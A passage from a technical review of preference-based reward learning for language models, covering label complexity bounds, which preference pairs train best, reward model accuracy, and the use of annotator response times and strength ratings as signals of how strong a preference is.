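To see how differently the two rules treat a weak answer, suppose there are only two answers, the good one's reward is R higher than the bad one's, and every judge so far has picked the good one. The fitted gap is then R, the largest allowed, but smaller gaps remain plausible. With w = 3, which gives the same limit as the 95% confidence interval for unanimous labels, n labels rule out gaps below about log(n/3).

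SI-CDB keeps the bad answer as the opponent until the smallest plausible gap reaches R/2. This takes about 3e^(R/2) labels, or 22 at R = 4, 99 at R = 7 and 445 at R = 10. A good third answer would usually displace the bad one sooner. The number of labels still grows exponentially with the range, at half the rate of κ.

GINOP drops the bad answer after five labels, whatever R is. Its rule counts uncertainty about the gap once, while SI-CDB's counts it twice, and after five unanimous labels this uncertainty no longer offsets the bad answer's low estimated reward. The learner doesn't know how bad the answer is, but it has enough evidence to stop using it. The κ in GINOP's bound therefore makes the bound loose in this case, although it could be tighter on harder problems.

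The proofs require widths much larger than 3. For 1,000 candidate reward functions, R = 7 and a million rounds, the formula in Ben Yahmed and colleagues gives a width of about 18,000. If a reward function predicts an even split on a pair that judges split 73 to 27, it loses about 0.11 per label relative to the truth, so GINOP would need about 160,000 labels on that pair to rule the function out. Anyone using the algorithm would have to choose a smaller width and give up the formal guarantee.

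Both rules also search over all answers and all plausible reward functions, which isn't possible for free text. A developer could approximate this search with a few sampled answers and several reward models, but the theorems don't cover the approximation. SE-POPO is easier to use with a language model because it only adds a term to DPO's loss.

### Does SE-POPO measure a different kind of regret?

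Zhang and colleagues write that SE-POPO avoids the exponential by adopting a "preference-based notion of regret", which compares policies by their win rates against a fixed opponent. They say that removing the exponential from ordinary reward-based regret was still an open problem.

The description fits POPO but not SE-POPO as a whole. POPO's guarantee is about win probability, but SE-POPO uses the lemma and the changing opponent to convert it into a guarantee about reward. The final theorem guarantees a policy whose expected reward, the usual measure of quality, is within ε of the best. If the theorem is correct, SE-POPO removes the exponential factor from the number of labels needed to find such a policy.

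The criticism is right on a narrower point, which is that SE-POPO's theorem covers only the final policy, while regret also counts the reward lost during learning. The theorem can be converted into a regret bound by running SE-POPO on an initial batch of labels and using the resulting policy from then on. With the best batch size, the regret is polynomial in R but grows as T^(2/3). SI-CDB's main term grows more slowly, as √T, but its bound also has a start-up term exponential in R.

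For developers who collect labels before releasing a model, the quality of the final policy usually matters more than regret, because poor answers shown to paid annotators do no harm beyond using up the budget. Regret matters more when the judges are users who need the answers.

A stronger objection to SE-POPO seems to be that the complexity measure in its general result could itself grow exponentially with the reward range. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a proof by Bakhtiari and colleagues that the conventional eluder dimension must grow with κ even when rewards are linear in known features. SE-POPO's general result uses a different measure, but it could have the same problem if it behaves similarly for sigmoid preferences. This can't happen with a limited number of unrelated answers and no prompts, because one feature per pair is enough. Flexible reward models need to be checked case by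 case.

### Is the localized analysis vacuous?

The dispute about SI-CDB is over a method its proof adapts from Bakhtiari and colleagues. They measured complexity only among reward functions close to the true one, which removes κ from that measure. They also added a separate term for the regret before the learner gets that close. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that nothing limits this term in general. In generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic bandits, they find it grows in proportion to T. Regret can never grow faster than T, so such a bound would be vacuous.

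This could happen, for example, because a good learner soon stops trying bad answers. Reward functions that are wrong only about those answers then remain plausible indefinitely, so a proof that relies on every plausible function eventually being close to the truth may fail.

SI-CDB's proof, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, instead counts only rounds in which the error is large on the pair that the learner actually compares. In those rounds, the label provides some evidence against the error. Suppose the true gap of a pair is R and a plausible reward function puts it at R − 1. Each label on the pair then adds about 0.7e^(−R) to that function's expected excess loss. At w = 3, the function is ruled out after about 4.2e^R labels, or 230 at R = 4, 4,600 at R = 7 and 92,000 at R = 10. The number of labels is large, but it doesn't grow in proportion to T.

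The charge of vacuity therefore doesn't apply to SI-CDB, even if Ben Yahmed and colleagues are right to make it against the earlier method of Bakhtiari and colleagues. The bound of Ben Yahmed and colleagues also has a start-up term that contains κ, so the two algorithms of September 2026 are more alike on this point than one would expect from the criticism.

That start-up term also qualifies their claim that learning from preferences is "as statistically efficient as learning from direct reward observation". The claim is reasonable in the long run. When two answers are close in reward, one comparison provides Fisher information of 1/4 about the gap, while numerical scores for both answers, each with noise of variance 1, provide 1/2 in total. Comparisons then need twice as many rounds, a constant factor. But with such scores a gap of 10 is as easy to measure as a gap of 1, so learning from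 them has no exponential start-up term.

### What does an exponential start-up mean for a real budget?

A term that grows slowly with T eventually becomes negligible, but this can require a T far beyond any labelling budget. In GINOP's bound for linear rewards with 10 features, the main term is roughly 20√T, ignoring logarithms and constants. If Γ_T is 100, the square of the number of features, as in the comparable bound for logistic bandits, then the start-up term is 100κ.

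| Reward range | Start-up term | Labels before the bound says anything | Labels before the main term exceeds the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,700 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| 7 | 110,000 | 16,000 | 30 million |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 221,000 | 12 billion |

The third column gives the point at which the bound falls below RT, the most the learner could lose. HelpSteer3-Preference, with about 40,000 pairs, would be past that point at ranges of 4 and 7 but not at 10. It is too small for the last column even at a range of 4, which requires 80,000 labels. At budgets of this size, the κ term still mostly determines the guarantee, even though it is lower-order.

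This describes the bounds, and the algorithms may do much better. In the example with two answers, GINOP stopped using the weak answer after five labels. Showing that some initial number of labels is unavoidable would require a lower bound, and SE-POPO's theorem suggests that a polynomial number is enough, at least under its assumptions.

How often developers can update the opponent may matter more in practice. In the theory for SI-CDB, GINOP and Li and Yan, the model is refit after every label, while the SE-POPO experiments used three iterations. In the staged example above, three stages raised the policy's reward by 6.5 units. That would be enough for chat, where a range of 3 to 5 seems plausible, but perhaps not for problems with checkable answers, where the reference policy can start much further from a correct solution.

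## Do closer pairs train better models in practice?

Comparisons carry more Fisher information when the answers are similar in quality, but many developers train only on pairs that a judge rated far apart. Experiments don't clearly support either approach. Part of the conflict arises because "gap" can mean a difference in ratings, in a reward model's scores, or in the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the two answers. Only the gap in the log-odds of judges' choices determines how informative a label is, and few of these experiments measured it.

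### What happens when developers keep only large gaps?

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested a procedure called direct Nash optimization on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o added its own answer and rated them all from 0 to 6. The researchers then trained the model with DPO's loss on pairs of answers whose ratings differed by at least a chosen margin. In theory, the procedure uses a graded target for each pair, but DPO's loss treats the chosen answer as certain to win. Keeping only pairs with large rating differences is meant to make this approximation acceptable.

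The table gives the results for five margins. The win rates are against GPT-4o, adjusted for length, with GPT-4o also as the judge.

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average rating of rejected answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The untrained model's win rate was 31.7%, so every version helped, and the margin made little difference. Each configuration ran only once, and the unadjusted win rates have standard errors of up to 1.9 points, so the 2.4-point spread could be chance. More surprisingly, 1,815 pairs did about as well as a set 82 times larger. Pairs with an obvious difference in quality seem to be enough to produce much of the gain.

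The sweep doesn't show that removing close pairs helps, because it had no unfiltered run. Raising the margin also changed where the answers came from. Pairs in which both answers came from the model being trained fell from 53% of the data at a margin of 1 to 14% at a margin of 5, and the rest compared one of its answers with one from GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues warn that the sweep therefore doesn't isolate one factor, and that a large difference in ratings isn't a calibrated difference in reward. They ran the experiments in 2024, on models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

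A comparison of whole datasets gives only weak evidence that pairs with larger gaps train better models. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the answers in five public datasets with one reward model. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer data, the score differences clustered near zero, and training on it raised a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks only from 50.1 to 50.4. Training on TuluDPO, a larger dataset with more widely spread differences, raised the same average to 54.0. But HelpSteer's weak result may have little to do with gaps, because the dataset is small and 35% of its prompts were of average quality or worse.

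Djuhera and colleagues also built a dataset, UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and scored 56.0. They kept pairs in which the reward model preferred the chosen answer, without setting a minimum reward gap, and filtered by the quality of the prompt and the chosen answer. Their first version, with 170,000 pairs, scored 54.2, barely above TuluDPO. Most of the improvement came after they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 general instruction-following pairs, so the result is better evidence for balancing tasks than for using pairs with large gaps.

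### Choosing which pairs to label

Filtering discards pairs that already have labels, while active selection chooses which pairs to show judges. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) selects pairs using Fisher information. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the setting as a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features from a language model's internal representation of each answer.

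In this model, the information that a label provides about the weights is p(1 − p) multiplied by the squared length of the difference between the two answers' features. Consider three pairs:

- The answers have equal rewards and a feature difference of length 1, so the information is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.
- The reward gap is 2 and the feature difference has length 2, so the information is 0.105 × 4 = 0.42.
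- The answers have equal rewards and are nearly identical, with a feature difference of length 0.1, so the information is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025.

A good pair combines similar rewards with different content, such as a concise answer and a thorough one that readers like about equally. The pair with the closest rewards is therefore not the most informative, and a developer who looked only for small gaps could fill a dataset with near-duplicates. The calculation also requires estimating p from the current reward model, and that estimate is unreliable early on. The survey therefore stresses that a selection rule has to balance exploring unfamiliar answers with exploiting what the model has already learned.

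Active selection works well in simulations whose judges behave roughly as assumed. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers who grade essays by comparing two at a time. When judgements had low or moderate noise, picking the pair whose outcome the model was most uncertain about gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise levels, picking pairs to spread the estimated qualities apart worked better, probably because very noisy judges make every pair look close to even, so an uncertain outcome no longer identifies a useful comparison. Replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin flips did little harm at moderate noise.

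### Does the best gap depend on the model?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured the value of each pair by its influence, an estimate of how much training on it reduces the loss on validation pairs. They divided 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the lowest third made the models worse at predicting held-out preferences. Training on the highest third helped at first, but then the held-out loss rose because the models widened the gaps on a few pairs while narrowing them on many others. Training on the middle third improved the models steadily.

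Computing influence took about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs on a 1-billion-parameter model, so the method uses two faster measures instead. One is the model's own implied reward gap after a short period of training, and the other is how much lower a pair's loss is for a second model trained on validation data. The method keeps pairs in the middle range on both. The next table shows win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback test prompts, against the same model before preference training.

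| Training pairs | Share of data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.6% |
| Random selection | 64% | 74.8% |
| Selected by GPT-4's ratings | 64% | 80.6% |
| Selected by a reward model | 64% | 82.7% |
| Middle range on both measures | 64% | 84.0% |
| Pairs that the method dropped | 36% | 64.3% |

The random selection serves as a control, showing that having less data did not itself cause the improvement. The method's advantage was less consistent on Qwen3-8B, where an existing margin-based method scored slightly higher on the same test (67.8% against 67.3%). The method also picked different pairs for different models, with more overlap between models of the same family.

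The implied gap describes what the model has learned, so these results don't show that judges were moderately divided on the best pairs. If the gap is still negative after some training, the model ranks the pair opposite to the label, and the label may be wrong or just hard to learn. If the gap is very large, the model has already learned the preference. The same pair can therefore be useful to one model and redundant for another, even though the judges' preference is the same.

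*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also works with the model's own gaps. It starts from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. SimPO multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by a scale factor before applying the sigmoid. If the chosen answer is already ahead by 0.5 per token, raising the scale factor from 5 to 10 cuts the strength of the training signal from 0.38 to 0.07. If the chosen answer is behind by 0.5, the same change raises the signal from 4.6 to 9.9. The flat part of the sigmoid thus filters out pairs the model already separates well, and the scale factor determines how large the gap must be before this happens.

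This may explain why settings that suit one dataset fail on another. Fan and colleagues quote earlier DPO results in which raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on low-gap data but raised it from 7% to 31% on high-gap data. In their own SimPO experiments, reducing the required margin from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on low-gap data but made almost no difference on high-gap data.

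ξ-DPO replaces both settings with one target for the relative difference in log-probability, and a pair that exceeds the target has almost no further effect on training. The recommended target is the 95th percentile of the model's initial gaps for low-gap datasets and the 99.9th for high-gap ones. The evidence that these datasets need different thresholds is thin. Fan and colleagues tried the 90th to 95th percentiles on one low-gap dataset and the 97th to 99.9th on one high-gap dataset, and in both cases the highest threshold did best, by about one point. They didn't test either dataset in the other's range.

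Ignoring pairs already separated by more than the target mattered much more. When the loss also pulled those pairs back towards the target, as IPO's squared loss does, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

### What reward do best-of-N pairs teach?

Developers often make pairs by sampling N answers, taking the best as the chosen answer and either a random one or the worst as the rejected one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* works out which reward such pairs define. The derivation is simplest if the rejected answer comes from a separate draw and the judge never errs. The fitted reward of an answer is then the logarithm of

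(probability that it is the best of N) / (probability that the model writes it in a single attempt).

Let F be the share of the model's answers that an answer beats. If each individual answer is rare, the ratio is N × F^(N−1), so the reward gap between answers at F₁ and F₂ is

(N − 1) × log(F₁/F₂).

The gap depends only on the two answers' ranks and on N. The formula gives the same gap whether the best answer is barely better than the median one or far better. If the rejected answer is the worst of another N answers, the gap becomes N − 1 times the difference in log(F/(1 − F)). The next table shows the results of both formulas.

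| N | Random rejected: 90th percentile over median | Random rejected: 99th over 90th | Worst rejected: 90th over median | Worst rejected: 99th over 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.29 | 6.59 | 7.19 |
| 16 | 8.82 | 1.43 | 33.0 | 36.0 |

With random rejected answers and N = 4, the fitted reward predicts that an answer at the 99th percentile beats one at the 90th only 57% of the time, even though the judge would always pick the higher-ranked answer. Rejecting the worst answer instead spreads the rewards of the top answers much further apart. Training the same model on the reward from random rejections with β = 1 multiplies each answer's probability by the ratio above, so the optimal policy produces each answer exactly as often as best-of-N sampling would select it.

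In practice, both answers usually come from the same set of N answers, so the better one always wins. As a result, no finite rewards fit the data best unless rewards are limited. When they are, the paper proves that the fitted reward gaps approach those in the formulas as N grows.

Increasing N makes pairs less likely to be ordered wrongly, but it also narrows the range of comparisons. As N grows, nearly every pair comes to include the top answer if the rejected answer is chosen at random, and nearly every pair compares the top answer with the bottom one if the worst answer is always the one rejected. The dataset then contains little information about the answers in between. In a simulation, large N gave better accuracy when pairs were scarce, but N = 2 did at least as well with 8,192 or more pairs and beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points at 131,072.

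On UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 matched the accuracy of 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The paper recommends large N when labels are scarce because it counts at most log₂ N comparisons to find the best of N answers, but log₂ N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A knockout among 16 answers has 4 rounds and 15 comparisons, so 2,048 such sets would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. Large N saves labels only if a judge can pick the best of many answers at a glance, which is more realistic for images than for long texts.

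### Should rejected answers resemble the model's own mistakes?

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* that, for tasks with checkable solutions, failures by smaller models worked better as rejected answers than a model's own near-misses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on correct solutions from a stronger model, then ran DPO with another correct solution as the chosen answer and a verified failure as the rejected one. On coding, all 18 combinations that used a smaller model's failures beat both versions of the model's own failures. As the share of failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0% to 100%, a 14-billion-parameter student's success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

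A wider gap in quality doesn't explain this, because random gibberish, the worst possible answer, added little beyond further training on the correct solutions. Real failures from other prompts worked better than gibberish, and so did failures with shuffled code tokens, so the rejected text has to look at least somewhat like code to help much.

The more important factor seems to be how likely the reference policy is to write the rejected answer. In one test, Cai and colleagues chose between failed solutions from the same source that passed the same share of unit tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, choosing the less likely failures gave a success rate of 63.1%, against 61.9% for the more likely ones. This fits the earlier argument that DPO can damage correct solutions when it pushes down wrong ones that share many of their steps. Every pair in this study has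 a nearly deterministic preference, so the results concern how similar the answers' content is, not how evenly judges would split.

### Why does theory disagree with practice?

Fisher information describes how precisely a label can determine a reward gap once the fitted gap is near the true one, but training starts far from that point. As Tsai and colleagues note, DPO weights the update towards the chosen answer by σ(−z), where z is the pair's implied reward gap. The model starts as a copy of the reference policy, so z is initially 0 and every pair has a weight of ½, however strong the judges' preference was.

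Suppose judges pick the better answer with probability p. At the first update, a label pushes towards the better answer by ½ with probability p and away from it by ½ otherwise. The average push is p − ½, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

| Probability of choosing the better answer | Average first push | Standard deviation | Fisher information at the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
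| 75% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At the start of training, one-sided pairs give a stronger and more reliable push than close ones. The average push is p − σ(z), which shrinks as the fitted gap z grows and reaches zero when z equals the true gap. For a pair where the better answer wins 99% of the time, the average push falls from 0.49 at the start to 0.09 once the model gives that answer a 90% chance of winning. Short training runs on obvious pairs can therefore work well, and close pairs become more valuable later, when the model already predicts the obvious differences.

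Learning from close pairs also depends more on the assumption that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If each pair is labelled once, 40% of the labels on pairs with a 60% preference favour the worse answer. A reward model can average out these errors across similar pairs if the errors are independent, but not if judges tend to pick the longer of two close answers or split evenly because they weren't paying attention. A large network trained repeatedly on the same records can also memorize the reversed labels. Removing pairs with small rating differences removes many of these errors, along with useful information.

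A fair test would keep the number of pairs, the source of the answers and the number of updates constant, and would measure the gaps with repeated human judgements. The margin sweep changed the amount and source of data along with the gap. The experiment on SE-POPO's opponents came closer to a fair test and got slightly better results with the stronger opponent.

### Can reward models tell the best answers apart?

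Theory predicts that direct comparisons help most when both answers are high-quality and close, but a reward model's accuracy on such pairs is hard to measure. Suppose judges prefer the better of two excellent answers 60% of the time. A perfect reward model would match only 60% of single labels, and one that gets the order wrong on a fifth of the pairs would match 56%. Telling these two models apart takes about 1,000 test pairs. If judges preferred the better answer 99% of the time, about 25 pairs would be enough.

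The same limit affects how to read the agreement rates Djuhera and colleagues report. In four of their five datasets, the reward model preferred the chosen answer in 70% to 80% of pairs. They interpret the rest as pairs whose recorded order is misaligned. But if each label had a 75% chance of favouring the better answer, a perfect reward model would also agree with about 75% of the labels.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* includes a harder test on grade-school mathematics problems, which pairs a correct solution with the highest-scoring incorrect one. The researchers trained reward models on sets of four sampled answers and varied how many were weak, middling or strong. Adding more top-scoring answers reduced accuracy, and removing some mid-scoring ones increased it. Adding high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy on safety data and general requests. Training sets made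 up mostly of very good answers apparently contain too few of the differences that these tests cover.

Even the mathematics test doesn't require choosing between two excellent answers. The reward model that scored its solutions already separated them widely, giving incorrect ones about 15 on average and correct ones about 25. A model could pass by recognizing errors, yet be unable to identify the clearer of two correct proofs. Landesberg's results suggest that such choices are harder, since GPT-5 agreed with the reference score much less often when the quality gap was small.

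## Can other signals of preference strength make up for one-sided choices?

To estimate the size of a one-sided preference, a developer can record how long each judge takes to choose, since people tend to decide faster when the difference is larger. The developer can also ask judges how strongly they prefer the answer they picked. In theory, either signal can make a one-sided pair nearly as informative as a close one. The experimental support is weaker, because most tests of response times simulated the judges, and response times from real annotators judging language-model answers didn't help.

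### Why do strong preferences give fast choices?

Psychologists commonly explain the link with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and moves at random, but drifts towards the better answer at an average speed r. After time t it equals rt + B(t), where B(t) is noise with mean 0 and variance t. The judge picks the better answer if the evidence reaches a barrier at +1 before one at −1, and the worse answer otherwise. Moving the barriers further from zero would describe a more cautious judge, who chooses more slowly and more consistently.

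Let Y be the choice, coded +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse, and let T be the time it took. At the moment of decision the evidence equals Y, so Y = rT + B(T). The noise averages zero at that moment too, and taking averages gives

r = E[Y] / E[T],

the average choice divided by the average decision time.

The model also determines the choice probability p. The average of e^(−2r × evidence) stays at 1 throughout the decision, so

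p × e^(−2r) + (1 − p) × e^(2r) = 1,

and solving for p gives σ(2r). The diffusion model therefore agrees with the Bradley-Terry model about choices, with a reward gap of 2r in log-odds.

The average choice is 2p − 1, or tanh(r), so the average decision time is tanh(r)/r. An evenly matched pair takes 1 unit of time on average, a pair with a 99% preference takes 0.43, and one with a 99.9% preference takes 0.29. Raising the preference from 99% to 99.9% changes fewer than one choice in 100 but cuts the average time by a third.

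Part of this inference works without the diffusion model. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) assumes only that people choose faster when the difference in value is larger. If people choose z over x slowly and z over y quickly, they prefer x to y, even if nobody compared x with y. Real choices and times are random, so "slowly" needs a definition. When the noise is symmetric and people choose z with probability p, the theorem uses the time within which the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of those choices are made. For a 99.75% preference, that fraction is 1 in 400. Estimating this time takes at least hundreds of judgements per pair, so giving up the diffusion model brings back much of the original data requirement.

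### How many labels do response times save?

The estimator in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* adds up the choices on each pair and divides by the total decision time. If 20 judges all pick the better answer and take a total of 6.6 units of time, it estimates r as 20/6.6, or about 3.0. With choices alone, the estimate would be infinite. The method then fits the weights of the answers' features to these ratios by ordinary least squares. If the barriers are at a and −a, the ratio estimates r/a. Dividing by a doesn't change the ranking of answers as long as a is the same throughout.

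The error in the ratio comes from the noise B(T), whose variance equals the average decision time. With n labels on one pair, the variance of the estimated r is therefore about 1/(n × E[T]), or (r/tanh(r))/n. With choices alone, it is cosh²(r)/n. At r = 3, a reward gap of 6, the numerators are about 3 with decision times and 101 with choices alone. At r = 5, they are about 5 and 5,500. The table uses these variances to show how many labels are needed to measure the reward gap with a standard error of 0.5.

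| Probability of choosing the better answer | Reward gap (2r) | Average decision time | Labels, choices only | Labels, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 16 | 16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.91 | 21 | 18 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.73 | 44 | 22 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.43 | 404 | 38 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.29 | 4,004 | 55 |

When decision times are recorded, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the gap instead of exponentially. Decision times add little for close pairs because their average barely changes near r = 0. Doubling r from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens it by only 1%. In every row, the number of labels needed with decision times, multiplied by the average decision time, is about 16, so an hour of deliberation is equally informative whichever pair the judges consider.

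Response times also help when judges compare two good answers indirectly, by judging each against a weak one. In the example with rewards of 6, 5 and 0, they reduce the number of labels needed from 8,000 to about 350. That is still about ten times the 35 labels needed to compare the good answers directly without response times.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* tests its estimator in simulations where a learning algorithm selects the best option after 50 questions. When the algorithm used only choices, its accuracy rose as preferences grew stronger, but then fell. Adding response times improved accuracy, particularly when preferences were strong. The researchers then fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, and simulated questioning them under a limited time budget. Response times consistently reduced mistakes. Without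 them, concentrating on close pairs did worse than spreading the questions out, because the algorithm had to estimate which pairs were close and because people take longer to choose between close options. These simulations show how much response times help if the diffusion model is right, but don't test whether it is.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which leaves no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train a model to predict each pair's average time, t. The obvious next step is to minimize (Y − rt)², but any error in t then passes straight to the reward. If the true r is 3 and the predicted time is 20% too short, the fitted r is 3.75. Their loss adds a correction that uses the recorded time T and a rough first estimate r₀, which can come from choices alone:

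(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)².

The errors in t and r₀ now multiply, so the result is accurate if either error is small. With r₀ = 2.7 and the same error in t, the fitted r is 3.08.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate grows linearly with the size of the rewards, while with choices alone it grows exponentially. For a single repeated pair, their theorem gives the same constants as above.

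They simulated all the choices and times in their experiments, including those on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images, for which a reward model supplied the true rewards. Their loss gave more accurate reward estimates than choices alone. In one test with 2,000 pairs, they raised the barrier from 0.5 to 2.5, which makes choices more one-sided. The squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 with choices alone, but only from 9.3 to 10.1 with their loss. The benefit was smaller when they used the estimated rewards to pick the better option. At the highest barrier, regret was 0.38 with choices alone, 0.32 with the simpler loss, and 0.31 with their loss.

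### Do real annotators' response times help?

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of response times within groups of similar judgements. A group might contain one annotator's judgements, so that the method doesn't mistake a slow reader for an undecided one. ResponseRank sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger gaps. For two comparisons with fitted gaps s₁ (the faster) and s₂, it maximizes

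e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last and so pushes the other gaps above zero. The formula gives a score of 0.62 to gaps of 3 and 1 and 0.41 to gaps of 2 and 2, so it favours a larger gap for the faster choice. The Bradley-Terry likelihood, which doesn't use response times, is higher for the equal gaps (0.78) than for gaps of 3 and 1 (0.70). The two methods are identical for a group with only one comparison.

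On synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well, even though response speeds varied between groups. A method that converted response times to reward gaps with a fixed formula did worse than one that ignored them.

Few preference datasets record response times, but MultiPref does. Kaufmann and colleagues used it to train reward models with three signals of preference strength, then tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Using agreement among annotators raised the score by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' own ratings of each preference as clear or slight added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times did poorly, even though the method grouped judgements by annotator and length.

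The recorded times may have been misleading because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several categories and justify their answers. A simpler interface might produce more useful times. Agreement is a summary of several choices, so its success isn't evidence for a signal beyond choices. MultiPref's four annotators per pair would all agree on 96% of pairs with a 99% preference and on 99.6% of pairs with a 99.9% preference, so their agreement hardly distinguishes the two preference strengths.

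### What else affects response times?

Judges have to read two answers before comparing them. Diffusion models usually subtract a fixed amount of time for taking in the options, and omitting this step made little difference in simulations on the three human datasets. But Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks this time may depend on the text. Suppose judges read for an average of one minute, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and then take an average of 5 seconds to decide when the pair is evenly matched. Average decision times for pairs with 99% and 99.9% preferences would then differ by only 0.7 seconds. Distinguishing these two preferences would take about 7,500 judgements of each pair using response times, but about 1,100 using choices.

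Interruptions make strong preferences look weak. If one judgement in 20 includes a break of 10 time units, the average time at r = 3 rises from 0.33 to 0.83 and the estimated r falls to 1.2. Discarding very long times would help, but a developer can't easily tell a short distraction from a hard decision.

Annotators also differ in how much evidence they need before choosing. The ratio estimates r/a, so an annotator who needs half as much evidence appears to have preferences twice as strong. Grouping judgements by annotator reduces this problem but requires knowing who made each one.

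Differences in taste can hide the average preference. Suppose 70% of judges mildly prefer answer A, with r = 0.8, and 30% strongly prefer B, with r = 3 in B's favour. A wins 58% of the choices, although the average r favours B by 0.34. The average choice divided by the average time still favours A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving faster choices more weight. With a barrier of 1, a choice made in 0.2 time units counts four times as much as one made in 0.5.

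They prove that the weighted average converges to the true average preference even if each anonymous judge makes only one choice. They also show how to estimate the barrier from the same data, provided all judges share it. On synthetic data and a dataset of human choices between sooner and later rewards, the method did about as well as one that was given the barrier. A method that used only choices remained biased even with more data.

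Giving fast choices more weight also lets hasty annotators distort the results. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a tenth of annotators just pick the longer one, in a twentieth of the usual time. With the barrier known to be 1, each of those picks gets a weight of 19. The average r is then 1.9 in favour of the longer answer, a reward gap of 3.8, whereas choices alone would give a gap of 0.2. Annotators paid per comparison have a reason to hurry, and if they knew that developers used their response times, they could hurry or delay on purpose.

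Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt a reward model to a new person from a few example choices. They prove that a one-layer network can't always adapt correctly from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and report that adding response times solves the problem. The limit seems to come from the network, since ordinary maximum likelihood can recover a person's feature weights from enough choices.

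AI judges have no comparable response time. A language model that replies with a single letter does the same computation for an obvious pair as for a close pair of the same length. A model that reasons before answering may write more about some pairs, but the length also depends on the task and the model's training. The probability a judge assigns to each verdict is a more direct signal, although Landesberg found such probabilities badly overconfident.

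### Asking judges how strong a preference is

Strength ratings avoid the problems of timing and could in principle restore most of the lost information. Suppose two good answers lead a weak one by 5 and 6, and judges say "much better" only when they perceive a gap above 5, with the same noise as in ordinary choices. They would say it 50% of the time for the first answer and 73% for the second, so a developer could tell the two answers apart with about 130 labels instead of 8,000. But this requires judges to use the same threshold, and the HelpSteer data suggest that annotation companies may train their staff to use the same scale differently.

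Meta used strength ratings to train reward models for Llama 2 in 2023. As Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, the loss included a margin m that depended on the rating:

−log σ(reward gap − m).

At a reward gap of 3, the slope of this loss is 0.05 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 3, so training widens the gap for longer. The margin improved the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose answers differed clearly. However, it only shifts the flat part of the sigmoid, and unanimous labels still imply an infinite gap. The developer also has to decide how many units of reward "much better" should count as.

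NVIDIA's researchers multiplied the loss by the rating instead, so a pair rated 3 counts as much as three pairs rated 1. They found this worked better than a margin for training reward models. Chittepu and colleagues found the opposite for DPO. In their main experiment, a model trained with margins beat plain DPO on 61.3% of prompts, while one trained with multiplied losses beat it on 53.7%.

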